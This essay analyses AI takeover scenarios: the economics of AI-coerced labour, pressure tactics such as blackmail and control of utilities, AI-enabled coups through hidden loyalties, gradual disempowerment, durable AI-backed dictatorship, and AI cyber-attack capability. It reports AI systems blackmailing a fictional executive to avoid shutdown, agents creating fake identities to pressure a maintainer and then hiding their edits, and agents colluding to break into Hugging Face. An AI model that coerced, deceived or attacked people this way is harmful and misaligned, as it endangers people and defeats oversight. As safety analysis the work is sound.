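If free workers are more productive but also much more expensive, a selfish owner will keep using slaves. According to Domar, slavery eventually loses its financial advantage when population growth pushes wages down to subsistence, because a free worker then costs hardly more than a slave.

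The Black Death is a problem for this theory. It made labour much scarcer in England, yet serfdom did not return, and Domar admitted he had no good economic explanation. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* summarises the work of other historians, who argue that scarcity helped peasants by giving them better places to go.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky fit both effects into one model. An employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", their shorthand for every tool of coercion, and offers the worker a contract. The worker accepts if

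expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ *ū* − *g*

where *ū* is the value of the worker's best alternative and *g* is the harm the employer can inflict on a worker who refuses. If the alternative is worth 50 and the employer can inflict 20 worth of harm, the worker will accept a job worth only 30. Scarce labour raises the value of what workers produce, which encourages coercion. It can also improve their alternatives, which discourages coercion, and the net result depends on which effect is larger.

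In the model, coercion makes people work harder but always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker. Employers who want more effort also use more force, because they would otherwise have to pay for success more often and so save more by making refusal painful. Workers with poor alternatives face the most coercion.

This last result is the most worrying for a world under AI control. An ordinary employer has limited influence over *ū*, because a worker who escapes can look for a job elsewhere. AI systems that controlled all the employers, shops and power stations could make every alternative bad. They could also make coercion cheaper, because software can watch a large workforce with few human guards.

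The model is more reassuring about skilled work. Workers who expect coercion avoid learning skills that make them more valuable to their current employer and put more effort into skills that would help them leave. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest this may help explain why coercion is common in hard, low-skill work and fairly rare in work that needs care or specialised training. Running a chip factory takes both care and training, and a resentful technician could do a lot of damage while appearing clumsy. Close monitoring would catch some of this, but only if the AI understood the job well enough to recognise bad work.

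### How long would it keep paying?

In an example with invented numbers, an AI needs a technician at a power plant. A free technician does work worth $100,000 a year and asks for $70,000, which leaves the AI with $30,000. A captive does less careful work worth $80,000 and costs $10,000 to feed and house and $25,000 to guard, which leaves $45,000. If we count guarding as part of subsistence, Domar's rule favours force, because the free technician produces $20,000 more but costs $35,000 more.

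Now add a robot that works as well as the free technician. It costs $400,000 a year to build and run, and that cost falls by 30% each year. The robot becomes the better choice once it leaves the AI with more than $45,000, which means once it costs less than $55,000:

400,000 × 0.7^*t* = 55,000, so *t* ≈ 5.6 years

Changing the assumptions gives different periods:

| Yearly fall in the robot's cost | Guarding costs $25,000 | Guarding costs $5,000 |
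|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.8 years | 23.1 years |
| 30% | 5.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3.5 years |

Making guards much cheaper prolongs the captivity by a few months or a few years. How fast robots improve makes a far bigger difference, and could determine whether the captivity is a short emergency or lasts most of someone's working life.

Capturing people also has an upfront cost, which the table leaves out. In the 30% case with expensive guards, force saves the AI $15,000 a year compared with wages for about five years, then a shrinking amount until the robot becomes cheaper than the captive. These savings total about $78,000 per technician. If seizing and confining a technician, and repairing what they sabotage, cost more than that, the AI would save money by paying wages from the first day. Wages might also cost the AI less than $70,000 a year, because a system that owned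 the factories could pay in houses and medicine that used up few of its resources. If they cost less than $55,000, hiring a free technician would be cheaper than force even without the upfront cost.

An AI could therefore have a real motive to enslave people for their labour, but the motive would probably last only until machines became cheap enough to replace them. To keep people enslaved permanently, the AI would need some other reason. The end of the labour motive might not help the captives, since they would also lose their bargaining power. Whether the AI then spared them would depend on whether it cared about them at all.

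### Ways to apply pressure

Coercive employers rarely rely on one method. Those in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's historical examples combined several, such as guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and paramilitaries. An AI system without a body could not physically guard workers, but it could carry out many of the threats on the ILO's list. With access to the right records, it could stop someone's wages, report them to the police or keep them out of future jobs.

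Blackmail needs only a damaging secret and a way to reveal it. It works best on a few people in important positions and becomes less useful as the number of victims grows, because any one of them might go to the authorities or confess.

Control over electricity, water, medicine or payments would let an AI threaten many more people, but carrying out the threat could harm the workers it needs. An AI that cut off a city's heating to punish a strike, for example, could lose the engineers it was trying to get back to work, and possibly its own power supply. The threat would be more credible against a town whose people it did not need.

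Surveillance can force people to do things only when it is combined with threats. It makes those threats more effective, because people are more likely to obey if they expect someone to notice when they don't.

Finally, an AI could work through intermediaries. It might pay a contractor to hire a manager, who would hire guards and technicians, so that hardly anyone would know where the orders came from. Each person in the chain could refuse, and if the AI's role were exposed, several might refuse at once. Human rulers who used AI to control a population would face a similar problem with their soldiers and police, unless they could replace them with machines.

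### An experiment with blackmail and an incident with false identities

Some evidence suggests that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, will put pressure on people. Anthropic published the best-known experiment in 2025, and Lakshana Palat describes it in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4, one of the company's AI models, access to the email of a fictional firm called Summit Bridge. The messages indicated that the firm would shut the model down and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In many runs, it threatened to reveal the affair.

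Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's earlier models resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas up to 96% of the time, the rate for Opus 4. Models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in these dilemmas, according to a technical account of the later work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026).

The 96% figure comes from a scenario that researchers built around a threat, a secret and an opportunity to use it, so it provides very little evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. It does show that a model could recognize that the secret was useful against the threat and use it for blackmail, and that its training at the time did not reliably prevent this.

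Anthropic reports that no Claude model has resorted to blackmail on this evaluation since Claude Haiku 4.5, which The Next Web (2026) dates to October 2025. The company thinks the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. According to Palat, Anthropic found that examples of good behaviour weren't enough, and that teaching Claude why the bad behaviour was wrong worked better.

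A perfect score on one famous test is encouraging but limited evidence, because a developer can fix the behaviour that the test measures and leave related problems in place. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic still treats this kind of misbehaviour as an active safety problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

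The second piece of evidence is *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes a cybersecurity test that went wrong in July 2026. Researchers ran seven models on a hacking challenge, 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

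In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers and professionals who might approve the change, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

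The attempt failed because a human maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no real-world harm, although it acknowledges that in several cases careful people only narrowly prevented the agents from succeeding. The agents were trying to solve a difficult puzzle, not to control anyone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that the puzzle had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and AISI can't say how far they understood that the people were real.

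These two cases fall far short of controlling a population. Coercion requires a real victim and a penalty to threaten, and each case lacked one of them. Claude's victim was fictional, and the agent had nothing to threaten the maintainer with, so refusing was easy. Neither AI had to keep somebody working for months, check the quality of the work, or deal with victims who talked to each other and organised. The evidence is more relevant to an AI that needs one person to do one thing. An AI might well need that kind of help during a takeover, and could need it only once.

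### Would an AI bother?

Perhaps an AI would never need force, because people would help it willingly. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, imagines a moderately clever AI planning to turn people into its minions by deceiving them into thinking the plan is their own idea. It wants them to build power stations and data storage, manufacture as many chips as possible, and mine rare earths, which is "too messy for robots". It also wants them to install monitors everywhere and give it control of their weapons. Stock argues that people are already doing all of this, with many working late into the night and countries competing to spend more.

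Stock is right that people build AI infrastructure without being forced to, so mass enslavement looks like an odd plan for an AI that wants more of it. But today's workers serve human employers, for pay, and can resign. We can infer little from their enthusiasm about what they would do if they learned that an AI had taken over and was directing their work towards its own aims. An AI that depended on voluntary help would have to keep people from finding out, or keep enough of them happy afterwards. It could also pay nearly everyone and coerce only the few who knew too much or could not be replaced.

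Stock also describes how a system could get rid of people. It would spend a century making itself indispensable and then switch itself off. He supposes that 95% of people would be dead within months without power, transport or water, and the machines could later restart and hunt down the rest. He does not believe in such doomsday scenarios, and this one requires an AI to wait a very long time. But if people chose to rely on a system until they couldn't live without it, a threat to withdraw its services might be enough to make them obey.

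Misaligned AI systems might instead trade with people or ignore them. The way people treat other species offers some support for this. People protect bees because they need pollination, mostly swim around jellyfish, and pay no attention to plankton. Being far more capable than another species makes it easier to dominate it, but also easier to cooperate with it or stay out of its way, so an AI's choice among these can't be predicted from its greater capability alone. Unlike people and bees, people and AI systems could also negotiate with each other.

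Trade is a serious possibility as long as people have something to sell, and in the worked example it sometimes works better than force. But trade and coercion can overlap. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coerced workers may earn nearly as much as comparable free workers, because an employer may want to reward effort as well as punish refusal. If AI systems offered a town good wages and threatened to cut off its water if it declined, the accounts would record the deal as trade, but it would also meet the ILO's definition of forced labour. AI systems could also look after people well while controlling where they live.

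The alternative, that AI systems would be indifferent to people, is less convincing while they need human labour for tasks such as repairing power stations. Indifference becomes more plausible once robots can do the work, and the danger then is that people would be in the way of whatever the AI systems did next.

The remaining objection, that machines would soon be cheaper than captives, is probably correct about labour, but an AI might control people for other reasons. It might hold some people hostage to deter the rest from attacking. It might restrict what everyone could do so that nobody built a rival AI, or keep a population alive in case of a breakdown that its robots couldn't handle. It might also have strange aims that involved people directly, such as studying them or making them behave in a particular way.

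Most of these motives would remain even if robots became cheaper, so they are more plausible causes of a permanent loss of freedom than the need for workers. Most would lead an AI to confine or supervise people, which need not amount to slavery. An AI worried about rivals, for example, would want to keep people away from advanced computers but might not care what else they did. Captivity for some peculiar aim could be much worse, and could meet the legal definition of slavery if the AI used people as it pleased.

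## Could AI let a few people rule everyone else for good?

Nobody has ever ruled a country alone. Rulers need soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and workers and taxpayers to sustain it, and any of these people can refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd. Officials can leak a plan, delay it or resign. Workers can strike, and people with money can move it abroad. Even a dictator who cares nothing for public opinion has to keep enough of these people frightened or well paid to cooperate, which gives everyone else a little protection.

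AI could remove that protection by doing the work. A ruler whose weapons, tax office and factories ran without people would need far fewer supporters, and those who used to do the jobs could no longer put pressure on the ruler by refusing to work.

Some invented numbers show how much the size of a conspiracy matters. Suppose that an unlawful plan needs 500 officials and that each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

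0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, the chance of secrecy rises to

0.99^20 ≈ 82%

Real officials don't decide independently, because frightened people watch one another. Large organisations have also often carried out terrible orders in silence. The first figure therefore overstates the protection that human staff provide, but a plan that needs fewer people is still easier to keep secret.

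The AI systems might refuse too. However, copies of one model tend to react to the same order in the same way, so a thousand copies resemble one official more than a thousand. If the model reliably refuses unlawful orders, the ruler cannot get them carried out, but if someone has trained it not to refuse, the ruler has an entire civil service that will obey any order. Much therefore depends on who controls the training.

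### Routes to seizing power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country, and that this could happen in established democracies too. They describe three routes, which suit different kinds of plotter.

A head of state or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Because the leader already has lawful authority over the staff, this could look like ordinary modernisation. It becomes dangerous if the systems follow even illegal orders and nobody else in government has the power to require that they refuse. The leader need not break any law until the day of the coup, and by then the people who might have refused to take part will already have been replaced.

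The head of an AI company has no army to automate, but could give the company's systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve their customers while secretly serving someone else. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and carry out a coup once the armed forces have deployed them. To instill such a loyalty, a few people would have to alter a model's training without their colleagues noticing. This would get easier as AI systems took over more of the work of building their successors, because fewer humans would see what was happening and one generation could pass the hidden loyalty to the next.

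The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials might have AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gather power until they could seize the rest of it. They would need a large lead and enough secrecy to keep it. If several companies and countries had systems of similar strength, each group would face opponents who were equally well advised.

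A real attempt could combine these. For instance, a president with private access to the best AI systems might use their advice to overcome political opposition to automating the army.

All three routes depend on AI that can replace people in most important jobs, including physical ones. Until capable robots are common, the plotters would need human technicians, just as an AI that had seized control would.

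AI-enabled coups are also dangerous for the plotters. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they have to trust the AI, because they can't easily use other people to keep it in check. This would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand the country to the person who asked for it, that would be some evidence that its developers had succeeded in making it do as it was told. So the ruled world requires fairly obedient AI, and a group that was wrong about its AI's obedience could produce the managed world by accident.

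### Officials who never leak or resign

Democracies can also lose their freedom without a coup, when an elected government uses ordinary state agencies against its opponents. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has posts at Harvard and OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, worries about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter" (the IRS is the American tax agency) in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026). Such AI agents would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if the government told them to go after its political enemies.

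Tax inspectors are a good example because they can do a lot of damage legally. A government with a few thousand human inspectors can't audit every donor to the opposition, and if it tried, some of them would talk to a journalist. AI inspectors could go through every donor's records in a week. Many of the errors they found would be real, which would make the audits hard to challenge in court.

Barak gives several reasons to take the danger seriously. The laws that restrain governments were not written with AI's abilities in mind, such as identifying people in anonymous data or making huge numbers of important decisions automatically. In the United States, Congress and the courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. And people with far more computing power than everyone else might turn it into political power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026)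 adds that AI makes surveillance much cheaper and less dependent on human labour, including in countries that are not historically authoritarian. Where cost rather than law kept a government from watching everyone, cheaper surveillance lets it do so without any vote.

One proposed defence is to train AI systems to refuse to help with power grabs. Barak thinks relying on this is "doomed to fail". He does not want an AI that leaks classified documents as Edward Snowden did, because he considers it undemocratic for a company to give its products that power. An AI on a secure network also knows too little about the outside world to judge whether its task is part of a plot, whereas a human official can go home, talk to a neighbour and read the news. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules, so there will be pressure to supply them with models that refuse less.

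These objections are stronger against AI whistleblowers than against AI systems that only refuse requests. An AI can refuse to invent evidence against a journalist without acting secretly on its own initiative or knowing much about politics. But a ruler could split a bad project into tasks that each look harmless, and no single refusal would stop the project. Barak would rather give courts, legislators, the press and the public their own strong AI to monitor the government. AI monitors can read huge numbers of documents, and their operators can erase the monitors' memory of what they read, so it may be possible to show them more secrets than any human inspector. Someone would still need the power to act on what the monitors find.

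### The dispute between Anthropic and the US government

In 2026 the American government and one of its suppliers fought over almost exactly this question. On 27 February President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay very hostile to the administration, they did so because the company would not let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's account, dates the formal decision to 3 March. The decision relied on two laws and allowed the government to bar Anthropic's products from its own work and its contractors' work.

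Anthropic challenged both designations in court and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation under a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation against a company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one.

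Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person". The majority held that it requires no hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. The majority also decided that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling. A permanent injunction blocked the designation that the California court had rejected, but the other designation still allowed the department to exclude Anthropic's products from military contracts.

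The government produced evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe reports that officials feared people might die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable. The government also has a democratic argument, since voters elect the people who command the armed forces but not the managers of an AI company.

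But the ruling makes Barak's prediction of pressure for models that refuse less look fairly sound. According to Mondaq, the majority reasoned that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. If that reasoning stands, the government can treat a built-in tendency to refuse as a product defect and buy from another company. Dispatches reports that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI quickly stepped in. A single supplier's refusal can therefore delay a government and make the dispute public, but can't stop it if it has other suppliers.

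None of this shows that anyone in the government was planning to seize power. Courts could still rule against the government, and one did. But the dispute does show that whether a state's AI systems may refuse orders is already a contractual question.

### Could such a regime last?

To rule everyone else for good, a few people would have to keep power for centuries after seizing it. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether totalitarianism is bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of people's lives, and in a 2005 summary on Econlib Caplan says the best thing about the main ones is how briefly they lasted. Hitler's Reich ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people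 after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. China returned to relatively normal life after Mao.

He argued that a regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the previous one. But as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state that shuts itself off will fall dangerously far behind them, and one that stays in contact exposes its future leaders to ideas that may weaken their commitment. He therefore thought the great dangers were any technology that solved the problem of succession and any movement towards world government.

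Dictatorships also fall because the people around the leader turn on one another, the public revolts, or the economy fails. AI would affect some of these threats more than others.

**Succession.** *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that a dictator's death has often given a regime the chance to change, and that AI leaders would be hard to "kill". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could store and copy a whole regime's values, so that loyalty need not fade from one generation to the next. This would be a very direct solution to Caplan's problem. But if the rulers' heirs can retrain the system, they can fight over what it should value, and the succession problem returns. If nobody can retrain it, the heirs are its subjects too, and it becomes hard to say that a few people still rule.

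**Elite splits.** AI would probably make splits within a regime rarer, but each one might be more dangerous. A dictator who needs fewer generals and ministers has fewer potential rivals, and better surveillance would help catch those who remain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also mentions lie detection, which developers are testing AI for. But a rival would only need to control the systems that command the army, rather than win over half of it. Rulers would also have to worry about hidden loyalties in AI systems that others built for them.

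AI would help a dictator most by preventing revolt. In the framework of *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), better surveillance lets a government spend less to achieve the same reduction in people's inclination to revolt. If machines fired on crowds instead of soldiers doing so, protesters could no longer hope that the soldiers would change sides. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because autonomous agents will escape their control and automation will leave growing numbers of citizens redundant and angry.

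The point about angry citizens seems weak, since people without jobs can't strike and they would face machines that don't change sides. Uncontrollable AI agents are a more serious threat to the regime. They might bring it down, but the result could easily be an AI takeover or a breakdown of order rather than freedom.

**Foreign rivals.** Domestic surveillance does not protect a regime from foreign rivals. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, says that a lasting regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this. AI could make it easier if it gave one country an overwhelming military lead. Countries might also create a world government peacefully, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that its constitution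 could last an extremely long time with no competitors and with AI to preserve it. Foreign rivals are a safeguard only if their political systems differ, however. Several dictatorships, each stabilised by AI and willing to leave the others alone, could last without any of them conquering the world.

**Economic failure.** Dictators often get bad information because their subordinates are afraid to report problems. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) models how this deception builds up, compares the model with Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940, and cites the fall of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu as a prominent example. AI could measure grain production from satellite images instead of relying on subordinates' reports. But it could also mislead a ruler who had trained it to flatter or fed it censored data. Repression can also hold back innovation, according to *Artificial Intelligence,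 Surveillance, and Big Data*, although surveillance data may speed up research on AI itself. This weakness might shrink over time, because a state whose AI did most of its research would depend less on free-thinking scientists.

How much of this would have to go right for the rulers? Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five threats has a 1% chance of ending the regime in any given year, independently of the others. With *n* threats remaining, each with a yearly chance *h*, the chance of lasting *T* years is

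(1 − *h*)^(*n* × *T*)

| Threats that remain | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| All five, at 1% a year each | 8% | Practically zero |
| Three, at 1% a year each | 22% | Practically zero |
| One, at 1% a year | 61% | 0.004% |
| All five, at 0.01% a year each | 98% | 61% |

Getting rid of four threats out of five would give the regime a good chance of outliving most of its subjects, but almost no chance of lasting a millennium. To last that long, it would have to make every threat extremely unlikely, including ones nobody has thought of. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk never changes, so it understates the chances of regimes that get better at surviving. Even so, it suggests that AI could produce very long dictatorships much more easily than permanent ones. A worldwide dictatorship that fell after eighty years would be a global catastrophe,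 but not necessarily an existential one.

The published estimates are low but not negligible. Caplan, quoting his own estimate on Econlib (2008), gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, rates expansionist, stable totalitarianism as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity. He reasons that totalitarian states are rare and that a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely. All of these are judgements rather than measurements, and Caplan made his before anyone knew what modern AI would look like.

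Martin also describes how a permanent regime might begin with good intentions. Governments could introduce intense surveillance to stop terrorists or rogue AI systems, perhaps for sound reasons, and never switch it off. Caplan similarly worried that people who want a world government to protect humanity from catastrophes might create the conditions for a worse one.

### Losing influence without a coup

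People might also lose their influence without anyone trying to take it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary competition could cause this as AI systems become better than people at more and more kinds of work. In a critique of the idea, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes how the process would run through three parts of society.

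In the economy, AI replaces workers first and then decision-makers, until humans are needed for neither role. In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read, watch and talk about, so ideas spread because they suit these systems rather than because they are good for people. Some of the content may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, the state comes to rely on AI for administration, which works well, but citizens have no real part in it.

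Each of these changes makes the others more likely. In a hypothetical country, firms that leave their decisions to AI do better than firms that don't. Wages fall, and the government gets most of its revenue from AI companies and very little from workers' income taxes, so ministers listen more to the companies. Voters might object, but they get their news and most of their conversation from AI systems that those companies run, and the case for further automation usually sounds reasonable. The economy becomes so complicated that regulators need AI to understand it. Any party that promises to slow down has to explain why the country should fall behind its neighbours. After thirty years the country still holds elections, but the winners can't change much.

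States have historically had to bargain with their citizens because they needed their taxes and their soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state with other sources of income and strength would have less reason to represent its citizens. The same loss of leverage makes a coup easier, but here it would happen through thousands of ordinary decisions, and no one would be to blame.

The end state is hard to classify because power might lie with AI systems, a few owners, or nobody at all, as in Alexander's imagined society of electric shocks, where everyone follows rules that no one wants. Kulveit and colleagues regard the outcome as effectively irreversible. If they are right, it resembles the managed world, except that there is no moment when AI systems take control.

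### Would people push back?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks events are unlikely to go this way. In a paper from August 2026, he accepts that gradual accounts are right to cover economics, culture and politics as well as technology, but he argues that they contain too little about how societies work. In these accounts, a population slides towards disaster with almost no opposition, whereas he argues that real technological change produces conflict that alters what happens next.

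Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to another. They leave out negative feedback, such as strikes, new parties, boycotts and changes of mind, which might reverse the trend. He also stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening, not only to what is happening. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, a public that expected to lose control to AI might act years before it did. He uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of break, which the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause.

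This is a good objection to any claim that current trends naturally lead to disempowerment, but it gives less reason to expect a good outcome. Two of the social mechanisms Jedlička lists, people's attachment to AI systems and lock-in, could speed the process up. Countries may also react at different times, and those that restrict AI could lose ground to those that don't. His argument is a reason to be less certain about the future in both directions, and he doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed.

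Barak argues in Windows on Theory that a permanent underclass could not last while a country remains democratic. Few politicians in either major American party are committed to free markets regardless of the consequences, and voters who agree on little else share a dislike of AI. If AI seriously hurt most voters economically, the government would have to respond, though it would probably respond better if it had a plan in advance.

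That seems right as far as money is concerned. Voters who lost their wages would demand an income, and a rich, automated country could afford one. But the payments would restore their standard of living, not their leverage. Someone who lives on a government cheque has less to bargain with than someone who can go on strike, and depends on future governments continuing to pay. Voters also react more reliably to hardship than to a loss of control that comes with rising comfort. If AI made people richer each year while their votes mattered less, they might never feel an urgent need to object at an election.

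Barak's argument also depends, as he says openly, on the country staying democratic. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the political system itself could stop responding, so pointing out that a working democracy would respond does not fully answer them. His argument does show that early resistance would come from people who can still withhold their labor, taxes and military service. They can force a change of course, and are likely to do so if the losses come quickly and hurt.

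The outcome may therefore depend on timing. Sudden mass unemployment would probably provoke a reaction while people still had leverage. A slower process that kept everyone comfortable could remove that leverage before many people noticed, and this is the most convincing version of the gradual account. Such a process would also make a later coup much easier, because the public would already be used to leaving decisions to AI and the state would no longer need most of its citizens.

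## How could AI disruption bring down social order?

Unlike the managed world and the ruled world, the broken world has no one and nothing keeping order. Hardly anyone would choose that, so order is more likely to break down because people fail to repair damage than because someone plans to end civilisation.

### What order depends on

A large city needs electricity before almost anything else. Electric pumps supply its water and remove its sewage. Its food travels from farms and cold stores on lorries that need fuel, and shops can sell it only if customers can pay. Payments need data centres and communications networks, which also need electricity. Some of these dependencies are circular. For example, engineers have to talk to one another to restore power, but the phone network fails if the power stays off for long.

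Order also depends on public revenue and a state that can enforce rules. Taxes pay for police, hospitals and pensions. Enforcement works because officers turn up and most people obey the law even when no officer is watching. Both become less likely if wages stop or people think the state no longer functions.

Most of these services can get through a short interruption. Hospitals keep generators, shops keep some stock, and governments can borrow. So a failure threatens order mainly when it outlasts the reserves or prevents people from repairing it. AI could cause such failures through attacks on infrastructure, rapid job losses, the loss of trusted information, or war.

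### Attacks on infrastructure

Suppose an attacker, human or AI, breaks into an electricity company's network and reaches the computers that control physical equipment (operational technology). The power goes out and stays out for longer than water pumps and phone masts can run on backup power. Other services then fail, and the crews who would repair the first fault can't travel, communicate or get paid.

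Nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about the early steps, and the results changed quickly. AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and has AI models attack them. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes operational technology, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version had completed both. Neither range had active defenders, and the models started with access to the network.

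In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test, a well-protected network that AISI had spent five months building with no deliberate way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

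| Range | What it simulates | Reported result | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 in May | No active defenders |
| Cooling Tower | A network with operational technology | Mythos Preview: none in April, 3 of 10 in May | No active defenders |
| Zero Energy | A well-protected research company | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 in December | Automated protection, but nobody responding to the attack |

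Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run. At that price, an attacker could try to breach a hundred similar networks for under $17,000.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. A fault in the simulated network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and one of the usual protections was off. The network was small and left out the cloud services that most organisations now use. Despite its name, Zero Energy does not simulate an energy company, so Cooling Tower remains the closest of these tests to an attack on a power station.

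The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test revealed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, sounds more cautious. He points out that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The two views are compatible because AISI is describing what the models can do, while Haigh is talking about the organisations they might attack.

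On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, about seven months after it first treated a model as "High". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The rating is OpenAI's own and measures capability, so it is only indirect evidence of how much damage anyone could do, but AISI's December results make the rating look reasonable.

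Refusals may protect people only for a while, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, in the first half of 2027 an open-weight model could come close to the abilities GPT-6 Astra had in September.

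AI agents have also attacked real organisations without their operators intending it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

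The Hugging Face incident is evidence that hundreds of agents can coordinate an attack before the company running them realises what they have done. It is weak evidence about physical damage, because Hugging Face does not supply water or power. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in AISI's own incident created false identities to pressure a software maintainer, and describes the incident as one of several across the sector. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

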